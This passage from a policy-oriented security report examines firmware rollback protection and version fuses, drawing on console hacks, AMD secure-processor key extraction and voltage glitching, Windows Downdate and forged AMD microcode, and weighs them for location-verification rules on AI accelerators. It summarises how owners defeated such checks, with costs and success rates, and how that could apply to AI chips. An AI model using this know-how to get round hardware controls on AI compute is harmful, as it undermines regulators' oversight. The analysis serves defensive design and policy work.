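| Xbox 360 reset glitch | The check on the next start-up program | A modchip at first, later the console's own controller |
| Switch USB flaw | Everything after the boot ROM | A USB connection at start-up |
| Xbox One voltage glitch | Everything after the boot ROM | Soldering, removed parts and many attempts |

Only the first two rows concern the counter and its check. Their known remedies are to put the version number under the designer's signature, compare secret values in constant time, and repeat the version check so that one disturbance can't skip it. The last three attacks would have worked just as well against a perfect counter. To enforce the version floor, a designer therefore has to protect the boot ROM at least as carefully as the fuses and find the ROM's flaws before manufacture.

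How long protection lasted varied widely. Xbox 360 owners could downgrade again less than eight months after the January patch, and the Switch's counter was useless on early units after 13 months. Both failures came well within an accelerator's three-year useful life, while the original Xbox One's protection held for 12 years.

### How well consoles predict attacks on AI chips

The comparison with AI chips is worth taking seriously mainly because the attacker owns the device in both cases. Nvidia, now the leading designer of AI accelerators, also designed the Switch's chip, and Temkin believed that the flaw in its start-up code affected the company's whole Tegra line before the X2. One mistake in shared start-up code can thus spread to several products, though this does not mean that Nvidia's current data-centre chips have a similar flaw.

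An accelerator owner may also need to achieve less than a console hacker. Most console hackers want to run unsigned code, but an owner who wants to avoid location verification only needs to start an old release that the designer has already signed, as the first Xbox 360 downgrade did. A government or large company that wanted to keep thousands of accelerators running would have a much bigger budget than console hackers had.

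Console hackers have advantages that money does not easily replace. Millions of people own the devices, many enjoy the challenge, and they build on one another's published work. A Positive Labs researcher returned to the subject after buying a used Xbox 360 for around $30 and finding broken circuit boards for almost nothing. A leading AI accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, so far fewer people can afford to destroy a few while learning how they work. A company that found an attack might keep it secret, which would slow its spread but make it harder for the chip's designer to discover and fix.

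The history of console hacking also supports Petrie's emphasis on attacks that are easy to repeat. A hobbyist can accept a console that needs several tries to start or occasionally breaks, but a cluster operator needs thousands of boards to work together, and soldering on them would make them less reliable.

Even so, having to work on each device separately would not stop every owner. If an attack took 70 minutes per chip, as on the Xbox 360, one test bench would need about 486 days of continuous operation to process 10,000 chips. With 20 benches, it would take just over 24 days, plus the labour of removing and reinstalling the boards. An owner who expected to use the chips for another two years might consider that worthwhile. A flaw like the Switch's would be much worse, because the owner could automate the attack across the whole cluster.

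The console record is therefore a better guide to where protection will fail than to when. The older cases may also overstate how long future designs will last, because AI is making some attacks easier. Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, cautions that the Switch 2 attack was not a one-click hack, and it did not break the boot ROM. Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, suspects that AI has also contributed to a recent run of PlayStation attacks. Coding agents can't yet do physical work such as soldering, so they will probably help attackers first with software flaws, which are also the easiest to exploit across a data centre.

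## Servers and PCs: downgrades by people who control the machine

A cloud company controls everything on its servers, including the firmware, which it can often replace over the network. AMD's encrypted virtual machines are designed to protect a customer's data even from that company. Researchers have broken this protection several times, sometimes using only old firmware. A regulator of AI chips would be in much the same position as the customer, because both have to trust a report from a machine that somebody else controls.

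### A patch that the operator could undo

The encryption depends on the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor with its own memory inside each server chip. It runs firmware signed by AMD and manages the keys that encrypt each customer's virtual machine. On Naples, the first generation of AMD's EPYC server chips, it also derived the chip's private attestation key, which never changed, from secret values in the fuses.

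Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, found a flaw in how one part of this firmware checked the signature of the next. The flaw let them run their own code on the secure processor and read the private keys of three Naples chips. Other researchers had reported similar flaws in 2018, and AMD had already fixed them in newer firmware.

The fix gave customers little protection, because the chip's permanent start-up code set no minimum version and accepted any firmware that AMD had signed with its current key. An operator could reinstall the flawed version and extract the private key. On some motherboards, the operator could do this remotely through the normal update tools.

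Updating the server again afterwards did not restore its security, because the stolen key stayed valid for the life of the chip. Buhren and colleagues described two ways to use a stolen key:

- A cloud company could sell "encrypted" virtual machines on servers with no encryption at all. It would have a financial reason to do so, because without encryption it can store identical pieces of different customers' memory only once and fit more customers on each server.
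- An administrator could tell a properly updated server to move a virtual machine elsewhere, pose as the destination and decrypt the data. The stolen key could come from any other Naples chip.

A firmware version floor on the customer's server would not have prevented the second attack, because the administrator needed only one chip somewhere that still accepted the old firmware, such as a used chip that nobody had updated. In a scheme where chips report their location, a stolen key would do less damage if the regulator kept a register of chips and expected one report from each, since the key can impersonate only the chip it came from.

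AMD told the researchers that it could not update the start-up code on chips it had sold. But it could change a fuse setting so that those chips accepted only firmware signed with a different key. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. Even if it had, the keys people had already extracted would have remained valid.

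The researchers proposed deriving each chip's private key from both its fuses and its firmware versions. AMD (2020) published its SEV-SNP white paper the following January, and that design's version-bound keys work on the same principle. Lendacky (2024), in *crypto*, added Linux support for SNP_COMMIT, the command that lets an operator make a firmware update permanent. Protection still varies between machines, and OpenBMC's *sysfs driver ccp*, a page of Linux documentation, describes a status file that shows whether the secure processor is enforcing rollback protection.

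### An old flaw that became usable years later

The missing bootloader floor on AMD's Milan processors had serious consequences in 2026. Shen and Qin got into the secure processor through a flaw that AMD had listed in a 2021 security bulletin. The bulletin gave no technical details, and nobody had shown publicly that an attacker could use the flaw. Shen and Qin worked out how to use it by studying the firmware, and told AMD on 6 January 2026.

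Shen and Qin installed the old firmware through the server's management controller, a separate small computer that administrators use to run the machine remotely. This gave them control of the secure processor, but not yet the root secret behind its attestation keys. AMD had stopped firmware from reading the most sensitive fuses but had not properly stopped it from writing to them, and they found two ways to use that write access to obtain the secret. In one, they burned their own signing key into the chip, which then accepted firmware they had signed and marked with a higher SVN.

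Fuses protect a version floor only if the owner cannot burn them at will, and in this case the old firmware could burn them. Caliptra's rule that only permanent start-up code may burn the version fuses would reduce this risk. The case also supports raising the floor after any serious flaw, even one that looks impractical to exploit, because an owner can keep a copy of the old firmware for years while waiting for someone to work out an attack.

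### Skipping the check with $42 of equipment

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) attacked the secure processor without relying on a firmware bug. They briefly lowered its supply voltage while its permanent start-up code was checking the public key that the chip uses to verify its firmware. If the timing was right, the chip accepted their own key instead of AMD's.

The attack needed a microcontroller costing about $30 and a $12 device for writing to flash memory. It worked on all three EPYC generations that supported encrypted virtual machines at the time:

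| EPYC generation | Successes with the final settings | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples (first) | 36 | 18,309 | 0.197% |
| Rome (second) | 6 | 3,467 | 0.173% |
| Milan (third) | 6 | 4,653 | 0.129% |

Each attempt took 3.14 seconds, mainly because the server could not restart any faster, so the equipment could make about 1,100 attempts an hour. The average wait for a success was 13.5 minutes on Naples and 46.5 minutes on Milan. Successes were unevenly spread over time, so these averages don't follow exactly from the rates in the table. Preparing the Milan system took less than four hours, and the attack then ran by itself. The microcontroller was small enough to leave inside the server's case.

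A version counter could not have stopped this attack. The researchers signed their own firmware and gave it an SVN of 255, the highest possible. Its signature matched the key that the chip had wrongly accepted, and its SVN met any minimum. On Milan, the start-up code also gave this firmware the secret for version 255, from which the researchers calculated valid attestation keys for every possible combination of firmware versions. A customer who insisted on the newest version would therefore have accepted a forged report.

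A counter can still make the owner's task harder by blocking the software-only downgrade. In 2019 the operator needed little more than an old firmware file, whereas the voltage attack requires soldering on each board. Running modified firmware also requires repeating the attack at every start. If a server had eight accelerators as vulnerable as Milan, and the owner attacked them all at once, the last would start after a little over two hours on average, assuming the attempts were independent. That delay would be only a nuisance for an owner who restarts the server once a month. Stealing an attestation key is worse for a regulator, because the owner needs to succeed only once per chip.

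Better defences have to detect the disturbance or make the chip tolerate it. Buhren and Krachenfels thought an Nvidia patent was promising, in which circuits with separate power supplies monitor one another's voltage and raise an alarm if one drops. They warned that some disturbances might still escape detection. Encrypting the commands to the voltage regulator would not be enough, because an attacker could replace the regulator. Putting the regulator inside the chip would leave the chip open to faults caused by electromagnetic pulses.

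AMD acknowledged the 2021 findings but made no official statement about them. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which addresses another attack that needs physical access, AMD says such attacks are outside the threats that SEV-SNP covers, although it released extra protections on 2 December 2025. Excluding physical attacks may be reasonable when a cloud customer trusts the provider to guard its buildings, but not when the chip's owner wants to escape a rule that the chip enforces.

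### Windows Downdate

After BlackLotus, Microsoft began protecting the Windows boot manager against downgrades. Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security firm SafeBreach, then looked for the same protection elsewhere in Windows and found that several critical components lacked it (*Windows Downdate*, 2024).

Windows Update checks the files in an update, then writes a list of changes, such as which files to replace, and makes those changes at the next restart. Leviev found that an administrator could substitute a different list after the checks had finished. Windows accepted the new list and replaced current system files with older ones that had known flaws.

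The PC then reported that it was fully up to date. Leviev also altered two maintenance programs that had no digital signature of their own. One then appeared to install new updates without changing anything, and the other stopped detecting damaged files. An inspection using the PC's own tools would have found nothing wrong.

The most important missing floors were in virtualization-based security (VBS). This feature uses a hypervisor running beneath Windows to keep passwords and other secrets out of reach even if an attacker takes over the main operating system. Leviev installed old versions of three of its components:

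- Credential Guard, which protects login secrets
- the Secure Kernel, which controls the protected area
- the hypervisor itself

None of them had a version check or a revocation mechanism that stopped the downgrade. Microsoft had announced VBS in 2015, so the gap had existed for almost ten years.

Leviev also found a simpler way around VBS. Administrators could lock its settings in the PC's start-up firmware so that nobody could switch it off remotely. But if one of its files was invalid, Windows started without VBS despite the lock. An optional "Mandatory" setting prevents the PC from starting in that case, though Microsoft did not officially document it until September 2024. An accelerator likewise has to stop if its location-verification component is missing or outdated. Otherwise, the owner can remove the feature by damaging the component's file.

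### What Microsoft changed

SafeBreach reported the problem in February 2024. Microsoft released an optional fix on 13 August 2024 and completed its protections on 8 July 2025, according to *CVE-2024-21302*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Completing the protections took 17 months from the report, nearly half the useful life of an AI accelerator.

Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) explains that the company had too many old files to revoke one by one, so it signed a policy that blocks outdated versions instead. An administrator who applies the policy also locks it into the PC's start-up firmware, and the PC will not start if someone later deletes the policy or restores an older one.

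This strict version remains optional because it carries much the same risks for honest users as the boot manager revocation. A PC may also restart repeatedly without an error message. The policy offers little protection against an owner who can change the firmware settings, because they can turn off secure boot and then remove the lock.

Microsoft added a milder policy that is on by default. The policy blocks old VBS files while it is loaded, but a user can still uninstall an update and start the PC. Two further measures make rollback less useful. The PC's TPM securely records the policy version, and Microsoft's attestation service can reject a version that is too low. On some newer versions of Windows, the PC also ties the encryption keys for VBS data to the policy version, much as AMD ties its attestation keys to firmware versions. A user can roll back one update without losing access to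 that data, but an attacker who rolls back further can't unlock it.

NVD's *CVE-2024-38202* records a security update on 8 October 2024 for a second flaw that SafeBreach had reported. Later that month, SafeBreach's *An Update on Windows Downdate* (2024) reported that Leviev could still take over the update process. He did so on a fully patched Windows 11 PC to restore one old component, which brought back a way of loading unsigned drivers.

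Microsoft fixed the VBS downgrade because it crossed what the company defines as a security boundary. It does not count an administrator gaining control of the Windows kernel as crossing one, so it did not fix the update takeover. A chip designer who reasoned the same way might leave out a version floor wherever only the owner could perform the downgrade, but those are the components where a governance feature needs one.

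### Forged microcode signatures

In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD about EntrySign, a flaw that let them forge signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces their explanation.

Signatures are safe only if it is impractical to find two files with the same hash. AMD used CMAC, which relies on a secret key, instead of a proper hash function. Anyone who knows that key can construct a different file that produces the same result. Every processor needed the key to check signatures, so an attacker who extracted it from one chip could use it against every other chip that shared it.

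AMD had also chosen a poor secret key. The one on an old processor was an example from a NIST publication, and AMD had reused it from its first Zen generation until at least the fourth. The key let the researchers create public keys that passed for AMD's and reuse existing AMD signatures on altered microcode. The attack required administrator rights, which a server's owner has. As with a stolen signing key, raising the minimum accepted version would not have blocked the forgeries.

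AMD sent a fix to its customers on 17 December 2024, and Google published the full details on 5 March 2025. The fix replaces the weak function with a secure one. It also updates the secure processor's firmware so the new check is in place before the main processor can load altered microcode. Ubuntu notes that a full fix requires new start-up firmware from the equipment maker, so an operating-system update alone is not enough.

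The repair therefore depends on rollback protection. In January 2025, after the computer maker Asus accidentally revealed that a fix existed, a member of a security mailing list asked whether a downgrade could bypass it, and Tavis Ormandy, one of the researchers involved, was not yet sure. If a server accepts its old start-up firmware, the owner can restore the weak check, and forged signatures will work again. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, warned of a documented way to roll microcode back. Customers who rent encrypted virtual machines can at least use the attestation report to check that a server has the fix.

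### Six ways for rollback protection to fail

The table includes two cases from the Xbox 360. Real attacks often combine several failures. On Milan, attackers could run the old firmware because there was no version floor, and they could then extract the root secret from the poorly protected fuses.

| Failure | Documented case | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The device has no floor | AMD Naples servers, 2019 | Build the version test into the permanent start-up code |
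| The designer does not raise the floor | Xbox 360 loader, 2007 | Raise it with every fix that owners must not undo |
| A component has no floor of its own | Windows VBS files, 2024 | Cover every component that the feature depends on, and stop if one is missing |
| A flawed version meets the floor | Xbox 360 hypervisor bug, before the January 2007 fix | Release a corrected version, then raise the floor |
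| The attacker makes the chip skip or misjudge a check | Voltage attack on AMD's secure processor, 2021 | Detect voltage disturbances and repeat important checks |
| The attacker can forge signatures or has stolen the signing key | Forged AMD microcode, made public in 2025 | Replace the faulty check or revoke the key, then block firmware that still trusts the old one |

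## What rollback protection costs legitimate users

Raising the minimum allowed firmware version takes away the quickest repair for a bad update, which is to reinstall the previous version. If a server starts crashing after an update, reinstalling the old firmware lets its operator restore service without knowing what went wrong. The old version has already run on the same hardware with the same workload, and the operator usually still has a copy. A corrected release takes longer because the designer has to reproduce the fault, find its cause and test the fix on every hardware model that might receive it.

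Makers plan for firmware downgrades. Microsoft's *Seamless crisis prevention and recovery* requires the update process to return automatically to the last version known to work if new firmware fails its integrity checks. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade" among the ordinary maintenance procedures for two of its AI servers. When rollback protection blocks the old version, the owner has to live with the fault, switch the device off or wait for the designer to fix it.

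### A security fix that crashed servers

On 3 January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that could let a program read data it should not be able to read. Intel supplied new microcode against one form of Spectre, Variant 2, and computer makers distributed it in updates to the BIOS, the start-up firmware of a PC or server. Some machines then began restarting without warning, and on 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing the microcode. Microsoft's *Update to disable mitigation against Spectre, Variant 2* quotes Intel's warning that the problem could cause "data loss or corruption" and adds that Microsoft had seen system instability do this.

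Dell's *Microprocessor Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2018) said customers who had already installed the faulty BIOS could go back to the previous version. Intel was also preparing to let its partners use older microcode. It acknowledged in a statement, which AskWoody reprinted, that this would remove the Variant 2 protection. Separate operating-system patches still covered the other flaws. By 8 February, 17 days after Intel's warning, Dell was issuing BIOS updates with corrected microcode.

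If the faulty BIOS had raised a floor, Dell's advice would have been useless, and customers would have spent those 17 days with servers that might crash at any time. A designer would have had good reason to raise the floor, because the update closed a serious vulnerability. Security fixes are the releases most likely to carry a higher SVN and the ones designers are under the most pressure to ship quickly.

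Microsoft offered an alternative, a Windows update that turned off the Variant 2 protection but left the new microcode in place. An AI chip designer could similarly include a switch to disable a faulty new function without a downgrade. For location verification, though, the designer would have to control the switch, because otherwise any owner could turn verification off.

### Phones that could not go back

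Google's May 2025 update for the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 series raised the minimum bootloader version. Google warned on its developer site that these phones could no longer install and start older builds of Android 15, and explained that the change blocked earlier, vulnerable bootloaders. It had made the same change to the Pixel 6 series with Android 13. 9to5Google's *Pixel 10’s May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026) quotes a matching notice for four Pixel 10 models.

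Google's notices also describe how the phone's two software slots, which are supposed to rescue it from a bad update, can leave it unable to start:

1. The phone installs the May update in one slot, starts successfully and raises the floor.
2. The other slot still holds the previous software, with a bootloader that is now below the floor.
3. The owner later installs a build in the working slot that fails to start.
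4. The phone falls back to the older slot, refuses the old bootloader and has nothing left to run.

To avoid this, Google tells people who install builds by hand to install the full May update again after the first successful start, so that both slots hold a version the phone accepts. Most owners never install builds this way, and 9to5Google expects the problem to affect mainly developers. According to users cited in Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026), a phone stuck in certain recovery states may need tools or signed images that only Google's staff have. Even with the counter in place, Google could remove that need by publishing a signed recovery image that meets the new floor.

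A separate Pixel fault was still unresolved when Google raised the Pixel 10's floor. After the March 2026 update, some phones from the Pixel 6 to the Pixel 10 series kept restarting. heise online's *Google Pixel* reports that Google at first recommended a factory reset, which erases the owner's data, and that phones stuck restarting could not install April's update. By June, Google's public issue tracker listed more than 400 affected users, and a new recovery tool worked for only some of them, according to heise online's *Bootloop on Pixel devices since March*.

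The update may not have caused this fault. In a statement quoted in Android Authority's *Pixel stuck in a bootloop after installing a recent update?* (2026), Google referred to an issue "following" the March, April or May updates and directed owners to customer support. Tech-ish (2026) reports that Google's support staff sent emails blaming a hardware partition failure, which a downgrade might not have repaired. But a Pixel 10 owner who had installed the May update could no longer test this by installing February's software. Notebookcheck adds that the same update fixed a freezing camera app but not a widely reported battery drain. An owner who wanted the camera fix therefore had to give up the option of returning to older versions while the battery problem remained unfixed.

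In January 2026, phone enthusiasts reported that new software for the OnePlus 13, 13T and 15 had burned a fuse in the phone, and that installing an earlier version left the phone dead. According to a warning reproduced by 9to5Google, installing unofficial versions of Android built before the update would also kill the phone, and existing repair tools would no longer work.

OnePlus confirmed the block, telling Android Authority that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades to strengthen security and would restore them in its next routine update (*Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it*, 2026). Until then, it said, customers who wanted an older version should contact its after-sales service. The company also confirmed that the statement covered its international software, which earlier reports had suggested was unaffected.

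The statement did not mention fuses. If the phones did burn one, OnePlus could still restore downgrades by signing the older software again with a higher SVN. DroidWin, an enthusiast site, later noted that OnePlus was releasing downgrade packages, which would fit this explanation. The worst of the harm was probably avoidable, because the phones apparently let owners overwrite working software with a version that would not start. A version check before installation would have blocked the downgrade and left those owners with a working phone.

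### Nvidia's Hopper firmware

Data centres face the same problem with more expensive equipment. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* records a fault in version 1.6.0 of the firmware for systems with Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200. In Protected PCIe mode, a confidential computing setting, a GPU might "fall off the bus" during start-up. The bus connects the GPU to the rest of the server, so the GPU is unusable until it reconnects. Nvidia told customers to use version 1.7.0 instead.

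According to the same page, Nvidia does not support downgrading from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use Secure AI, its confidential-computing product. This limit did not keep anyone on 1.6.0, because the fix for that version's fault was to upgrade to 1.7.0. Nvidia gives no reason for the limit, and "not supported" does not necessarily mean that the hardware would reject the older version. But if 1.8.0 had contained a similar fault, a Secure AI customer who followed Nvidia's rules would have had to wait for a new release.

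Even a permitted downgrade may not restore everything. According to Nvidia's *Known Issues* page for operators of its DGX H100 and H200 servers, customers cannot update the GPU firmware alone and must replace the firmware of the entire GPU tray, which holds the GPUs and their supporting chips. Since the 26.07.2 package, rollback fails for the retimer, a chip that cleans up fast signals between components. It fails even when the older package contains the same retimer firmware, which Nvidia calls "a design limitation".

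### The cost for 10,000 GPUs

A rough calculation shows how much the lost downgrade could matter. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers of eight, and installs a release that turns out to be faulty. Assume that:

- the fault disables 4% of the servers, or 50 servers with 400 GPUs
- staff need 24 hours to trace the fault to the update
- replacing the firmware takes two hours, and staff can do all 50 servers at once
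- a corrected release arrives 17 days after the diagnosis, the interval between Intel's warning and Dell's notice of new updates.

Two hours should be enough. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* gives about 11 minutes for the GPU tray and 68 to 85 minutes for the rest of the server. The loss is then

**GPU-hours lost = GPUs affected × (24 + hours of waiting + 2).**

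With a downgrade, the wait is zero. The table also shows a quicker fix and a slower one.

| How the servers recover | Hours each GPU is down | GPU-hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrade as soon as staff find the cause | 26 | 10,400 |
| New release after 3 days | 98 | 39,200 |
| New release after 17 days | 434 | 173,600 |
| New release after 90 days | 2,186 | 874,400 |

In the 17-day case, the fleet loses an extra 163,200 GPU-hours when the downgrade is blocked, as much as if the whole fleet stopped for a little over 16 hours. Some Pixel owners waited roughly 90 days for a recovery tool in 2026, though a large GPU customer could expect faster help.

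The real loss could be higher or lower. A training run spread across thousands of GPUs may stop when a few become unavailable, leaving the healthy ones idle until staff bring in spares. But if the fault affects only one mode, as it did on Hopper, the operator may be able to keep working in another. A downgrade would also leave those 50 servers without the security fix for 17 days.

The risk of such losses gives even honest operators a reason to delay updates. A company that knows it cannot reverse an update may wait a month or two to see how it works for other customers. Meanwhile, its chips keep the old vulnerabilities, and a regulator cannot easily tell whether the company is being cautious or avoiding location verification.

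### Ways to keep a working version

A second firmware slot needs little extra memory and protects against an update that fails immediately. But as the Pixel notices show, the older slot is a usable fallback only while its version is not below the floor. A designer can wait to raise the floor until both slots hold the new release. The chip will then always have firmware it can start, but any fault in the new release will be in both slots.

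Recovery copies raise the same difficulty. NIST's 2017 draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* covers rapid and secure recovery from attacks as well as protection against unauthorised changes. One way to recover is to keep a clean firmware image in protected memory. If that image left the factory with SVN 1 and the floor has since risen to 2, the chip will reject it. The designer therefore has to replace the recovery image each time before raising the floor.

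If the fuse burns only after a trial period, users can still downgrade while most faults come to light. Intel's warning came less than three weeks after Spectre became public, so a 30-day trial would probably have been long enough. But intruders and unwilling owners can also use the old version during the trial. That risk seems acceptable if the fuse burns automatically at the end, since 30 days is under 3% of an accelerator's three-year useful life.

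With a staged rollout, a company updates a few machines first. Google, for example, released the May 2026 Pixel update in phases over several weeks. If the company in the fleet example had started with a tenth of its servers, the fault would have disabled about five servers instead of 50. With no downgrade and a 17-day wait, the company would have lost 17,360 GPU-hours. That is still more than the 10,400 lost with a downgrade, but only a tenth of the loss from updating everything at once.

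Small test groups miss rare faults, though. If a fault strikes each server independently with probability *p*, a group of *n* servers will show no sign of it with probability

**(1 − p)^n.**

If a company updates 125 servers first and a fault affects 4% of servers, the chance of missing the fault in that group is about 0.6%. If the fault affects one server in a thousand, the chance rises to 88%. Staging the update also delays the security fix for the machines updated last.

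A maintained older branch suits customers who value stability over new functions. The designer keeps an earlier version in service and adds important fixes to it, with an SVN high enough to meet the current floor. Such a branch can also have a downgrade limit. Nvidia has a long-term-support line of firmware for its ConnectX-8 network cards and, according to the release notes, does not support downgrades to versions before 40.45.1020. The extra work falls mainly on the designer, who has to write and test each fix more than once. A governance feature would also have to be in every branch, since an owner would otherwise choose the branch without it.

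### Signing old code again

When a faulty release has already raised the floor, the designer can still give customers their previous code back by signing it again with a higher SVN. In the six-release example, suppose the designer then publishes release 7 with SVN 4 to close a vulnerability. Every chip that installs it raises its floor to 4, but the release makes some chips fail. The designer then changes the SVN of release 6's code to 4 and signs it as release 8.

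| Release | Code | SVN | Does it start on a chip with a floor of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Older and stable | 3 | No |
| 7 | New and faulty | 4 | Yes |
| 8 | The code of release 6, signed again | 4 | Yes |

Release 8 passes the ordinary acceptance test because its signature is valid and its SVN of 4 meets the chip's minimum of 4. No fuse has to change back, and releases 1 to 6 remain blocked, including saved copies of release 6. However, release 8 reintroduces the vulnerability that release 7 fixed. When the designer has a proper fix, it should publish it with SVN 5 so that chips that install it will reject releases 7 and 8.

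HP similarly used a new BIOS version to restore the microcode that preceded Intel's faulty Spectre update. Healthcare Innovation's *Spectre flaw* (2018) reports that HP withdrew its BIOS updates on 23 January and planned to publish a new BIOS with the previous microcode two days later. The update history of one HP laptop, which SANS Internet Storm Center reproduces, shows the version number rising with each change: 1.41A added the Spectre microcode, 1.42A restored the microcode from 1.40A, and 1.43A contained Intel's second attempt.

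HP planned its reissue for three days after Intel's warning. In the fleet example, a reissue that quick would limit the loss to 39,200 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the loss from waiting 17 days for a corrected release. The designer can work faster because it already knows that the old code runs, but it still has to check the new package, since other components may have changed.

Reissue is riskier if the faulty release is the one that introduced the governance feature. Suppose release 2 adds location verification, raises the floor to 2 and then starts crashing servers. If the designer re-signs the code of release 1 with SVN 2, customers get working chips, but those chips no longer verify their location. The designer can later publish a corrected release with SVN 3, but an owner who prefers the reissued version can keep using it indefinitely. To prevent this, the designer would have to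 add location verification to the older code before signing it, which takes longer and might bring the fault back.

Only the signing authority can reissue old code, even when the owner clearly needs it. The designer may decide that the product is too old to justify the work, or may have gone out of business. A government with power over the designer's updates could also forbid the reissue.

Owners of old Apple devices briefly experienced this dependence in July 2026. Gizchina's *Apple Just Fixed a Glitch That Bricked Legacy iPhones and iPads* (2026) reports that Apple stopped signing the modem firmware for devices such as the iPhone 4, the iPhone 5C and the iPad mini, then resumed. Apple had kept approving that firmware for years after the products went off sale, but when the approvals stopped, owners could only wait for Apple to restore them.

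### Who should be able to go back

Critics object that rollback protection gives the maker lasting control over something the customer has bought. JonLuca called Nintendo's use of fuses "worrisome" and saw it as part of a wider effort to stop people from modifying their own devices. Writing about OnePlus, Android Authority described downgrading as a "safety net" against battery-draining bugs, graphics drivers that clash with other software, and updates that remove a function the owner liked.

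Rollback protection is hardest for the maker to defend when an update removes a function. If an update introduces a bug, the maker also wants to fix it, and the owner mainly needs a way to cope until then. When the maker removes a function deliberately, no fix is coming, and only the old version does what the customer paid for. An update that adds location verification would belong in this category for an owner who bought an accelerator without it.

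Rollback protection also hinders repair and security research. An independent repairer may need an older firmware version to work out whether a fault lies in the hardware or the firmware. Security researchers run old firmware to study flaws, as Shen and Qin did on AMD's Milan processors. A version floor on those processors would have made it harder for outsiders to discover how poorly the chip protected its root secret. Designers could lend researchers chips with no floor, though they would have to track each one.

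The security argument for blocking downgrades is that a device can't determine why someone is installing an old version. If a careful owner can restore a vulnerable bootloader, so can a thief or an intruder who has taken over the machine. Google gave this reason for the Pixel 6 when its installation tool warned owners that the phone was running a vulnerable bootloader, according to Android Police. Most customers never choose to downgrade, and they benefit when attackers can't downgrade their devices.

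This is a good argument for blocking the vulnerable code, but a weaker one for blocking everything released with it. The Pixel notices concern a flaw in the bootloader, yet owners could also no longer install the older Android builds that came with it. A maker could limit the harm by signing an older build packaged with the corrected bootloader. MITRE advises designers to consider whether their product needs rollback protection at all, because it is difficult to build and can disable a device when it goes wrong.

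For an AI chip rule, the security reply is only a partial answer, because the rule exists to restrain the owner, not to protect them. But the rule does not require a ban on every downgrade. A customer with a faulty release could safely return to any earlier one that still verifies the chip's location and has no known way around the check. The designer can leave those releases above the floor and promise in the sales contract to reissue a working version within a few days if raising the floor causes problems. Without such a promise, the customer bears all the losses from the designer's mistake.

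## Rollback protection in today's AI accelerators

Nvidia says its H100 has some form of rollback protection. The product brief for the H100 NVL, one version of the chip, describes a separate security chip on the card, called the CEC, that checks the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start (Nvidia, 2024). Nvidia lists code authentication, rollback protection, key revocation and remote attestation among the CEC's functions.

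The H100 NVL keeps its start-up firmware in a separate one-megabyte memory chip. The CEC checks that memory before the GPU boots from it, so writing an old image directly into the memory should not bypass the check.

Nvidia leaves out most of what a regulator would want to know next:

- how many times the floor can rise
- whether it can rise at all once the card has left the factory
- who can raise it
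- whether the attestation report includes it

The last omission matters because, as in the worked case, an accurate report of the current release doesn't rule out a later downgrade. The brief also covers only a card that plugs into a standard server slot, not the modules that Nvidia mounts eight to a board in its larger training servers.

Petrie inferred from this passage that the H100 already has the secure memory that a firmware licensing scheme would need, since a chip with rollback protection has to store its minimum version somewhere the owner can't easily change. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of that memory is free. Petrie guessed that tens or hundreds of fuse bits are unused, called the public documentation "quite limited", and didn't know whether attestation covers the minimum version.

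### Cards with and without the security chip

Nvidia has published more about Ampere, the generation before the H100's Hopper. In the brief for the A16, an Ampere card for virtual desktops, Nvidia (2023) describes a primary root of trust inside the GPU and a secondary one in the CEC. A root of trust is the component whose checks all later checks rely on.

| Function on the A16 | Inside the GPU | In the CEC |
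|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Yes | Yes |
| Rollback protection | Yes | Yes |
| Key revocation | No | Yes |
| Firmware attestation | No | Yes |

Nvidia sold some of these cards without the CEC security chip. In an undated customer notice, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, Nvidia blamed a severe shortage of the chip and offered six products with or without it, including the 80 GB PCIe A100. The shortage probably dates from around March 2022, when Nvidia added the two roots of trust to the A16 brief.

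Two A100 cards with the same name and speed can therefore differ in their security features. Both have rollback protection, but the one without a CEC can't attest to its firmware or revoke a signing key. A regulator would have to take the owner's word for which release it runs, and if someone stole the key, the card would keep accepting firmware forged with it. Nvidia expected the GPU's own protection to be enough for most customers, but advised those with special regulatory requirements to review the change. On the A16, the part number shows which version a card is, so a regulator could at least ask for it.

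The Ampere table also suggests that both the CEC and the GPU in the H100 check for old firmware, although the H100 brief mentions only the CEC. A second check would help enforcement. An owner could try to remove the CEC or intercept its signals, as with other separate security chips, but would still have to get past the GPU's check.

Nvidia's account of how its GPU security developed provides some further support for this. Nvidia lists encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection (attacks such as voltage glitches) among the features it added in Turing and its successor, Ampere. Since the GPU part of the A16 has no key revocation, "firmware revocation" probably refers to blocking old versions. Nvidia gives no figures for how well the countermeasures work.

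### How Nvidia builds a ratchet

Nvidia calls its rollback protection "ratcheting" and documents it much more fully for two other product lines, DRIVE computers for cars and Jetson computers for robots. That documentation doesn't cover data-centre GPUs, but it shows how Nvidia has solved the same problem elsewhere and which decisions it left to its customers.

Nvidia's *Ratcheting*, written for an older release of the DRIVE software, gives the fullest account. Each program has a software version in its signed header, and the chip holds a hardware version in fuses. The chip compares the two using the acceptance rule from the first section. If the software version is too low, the chip goes into recovery or tries its other copy of the boot software.

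For Nvidia's own programs, the hardware version has two parts:

**floor = value set in the factory + number of field fuses burned later.**

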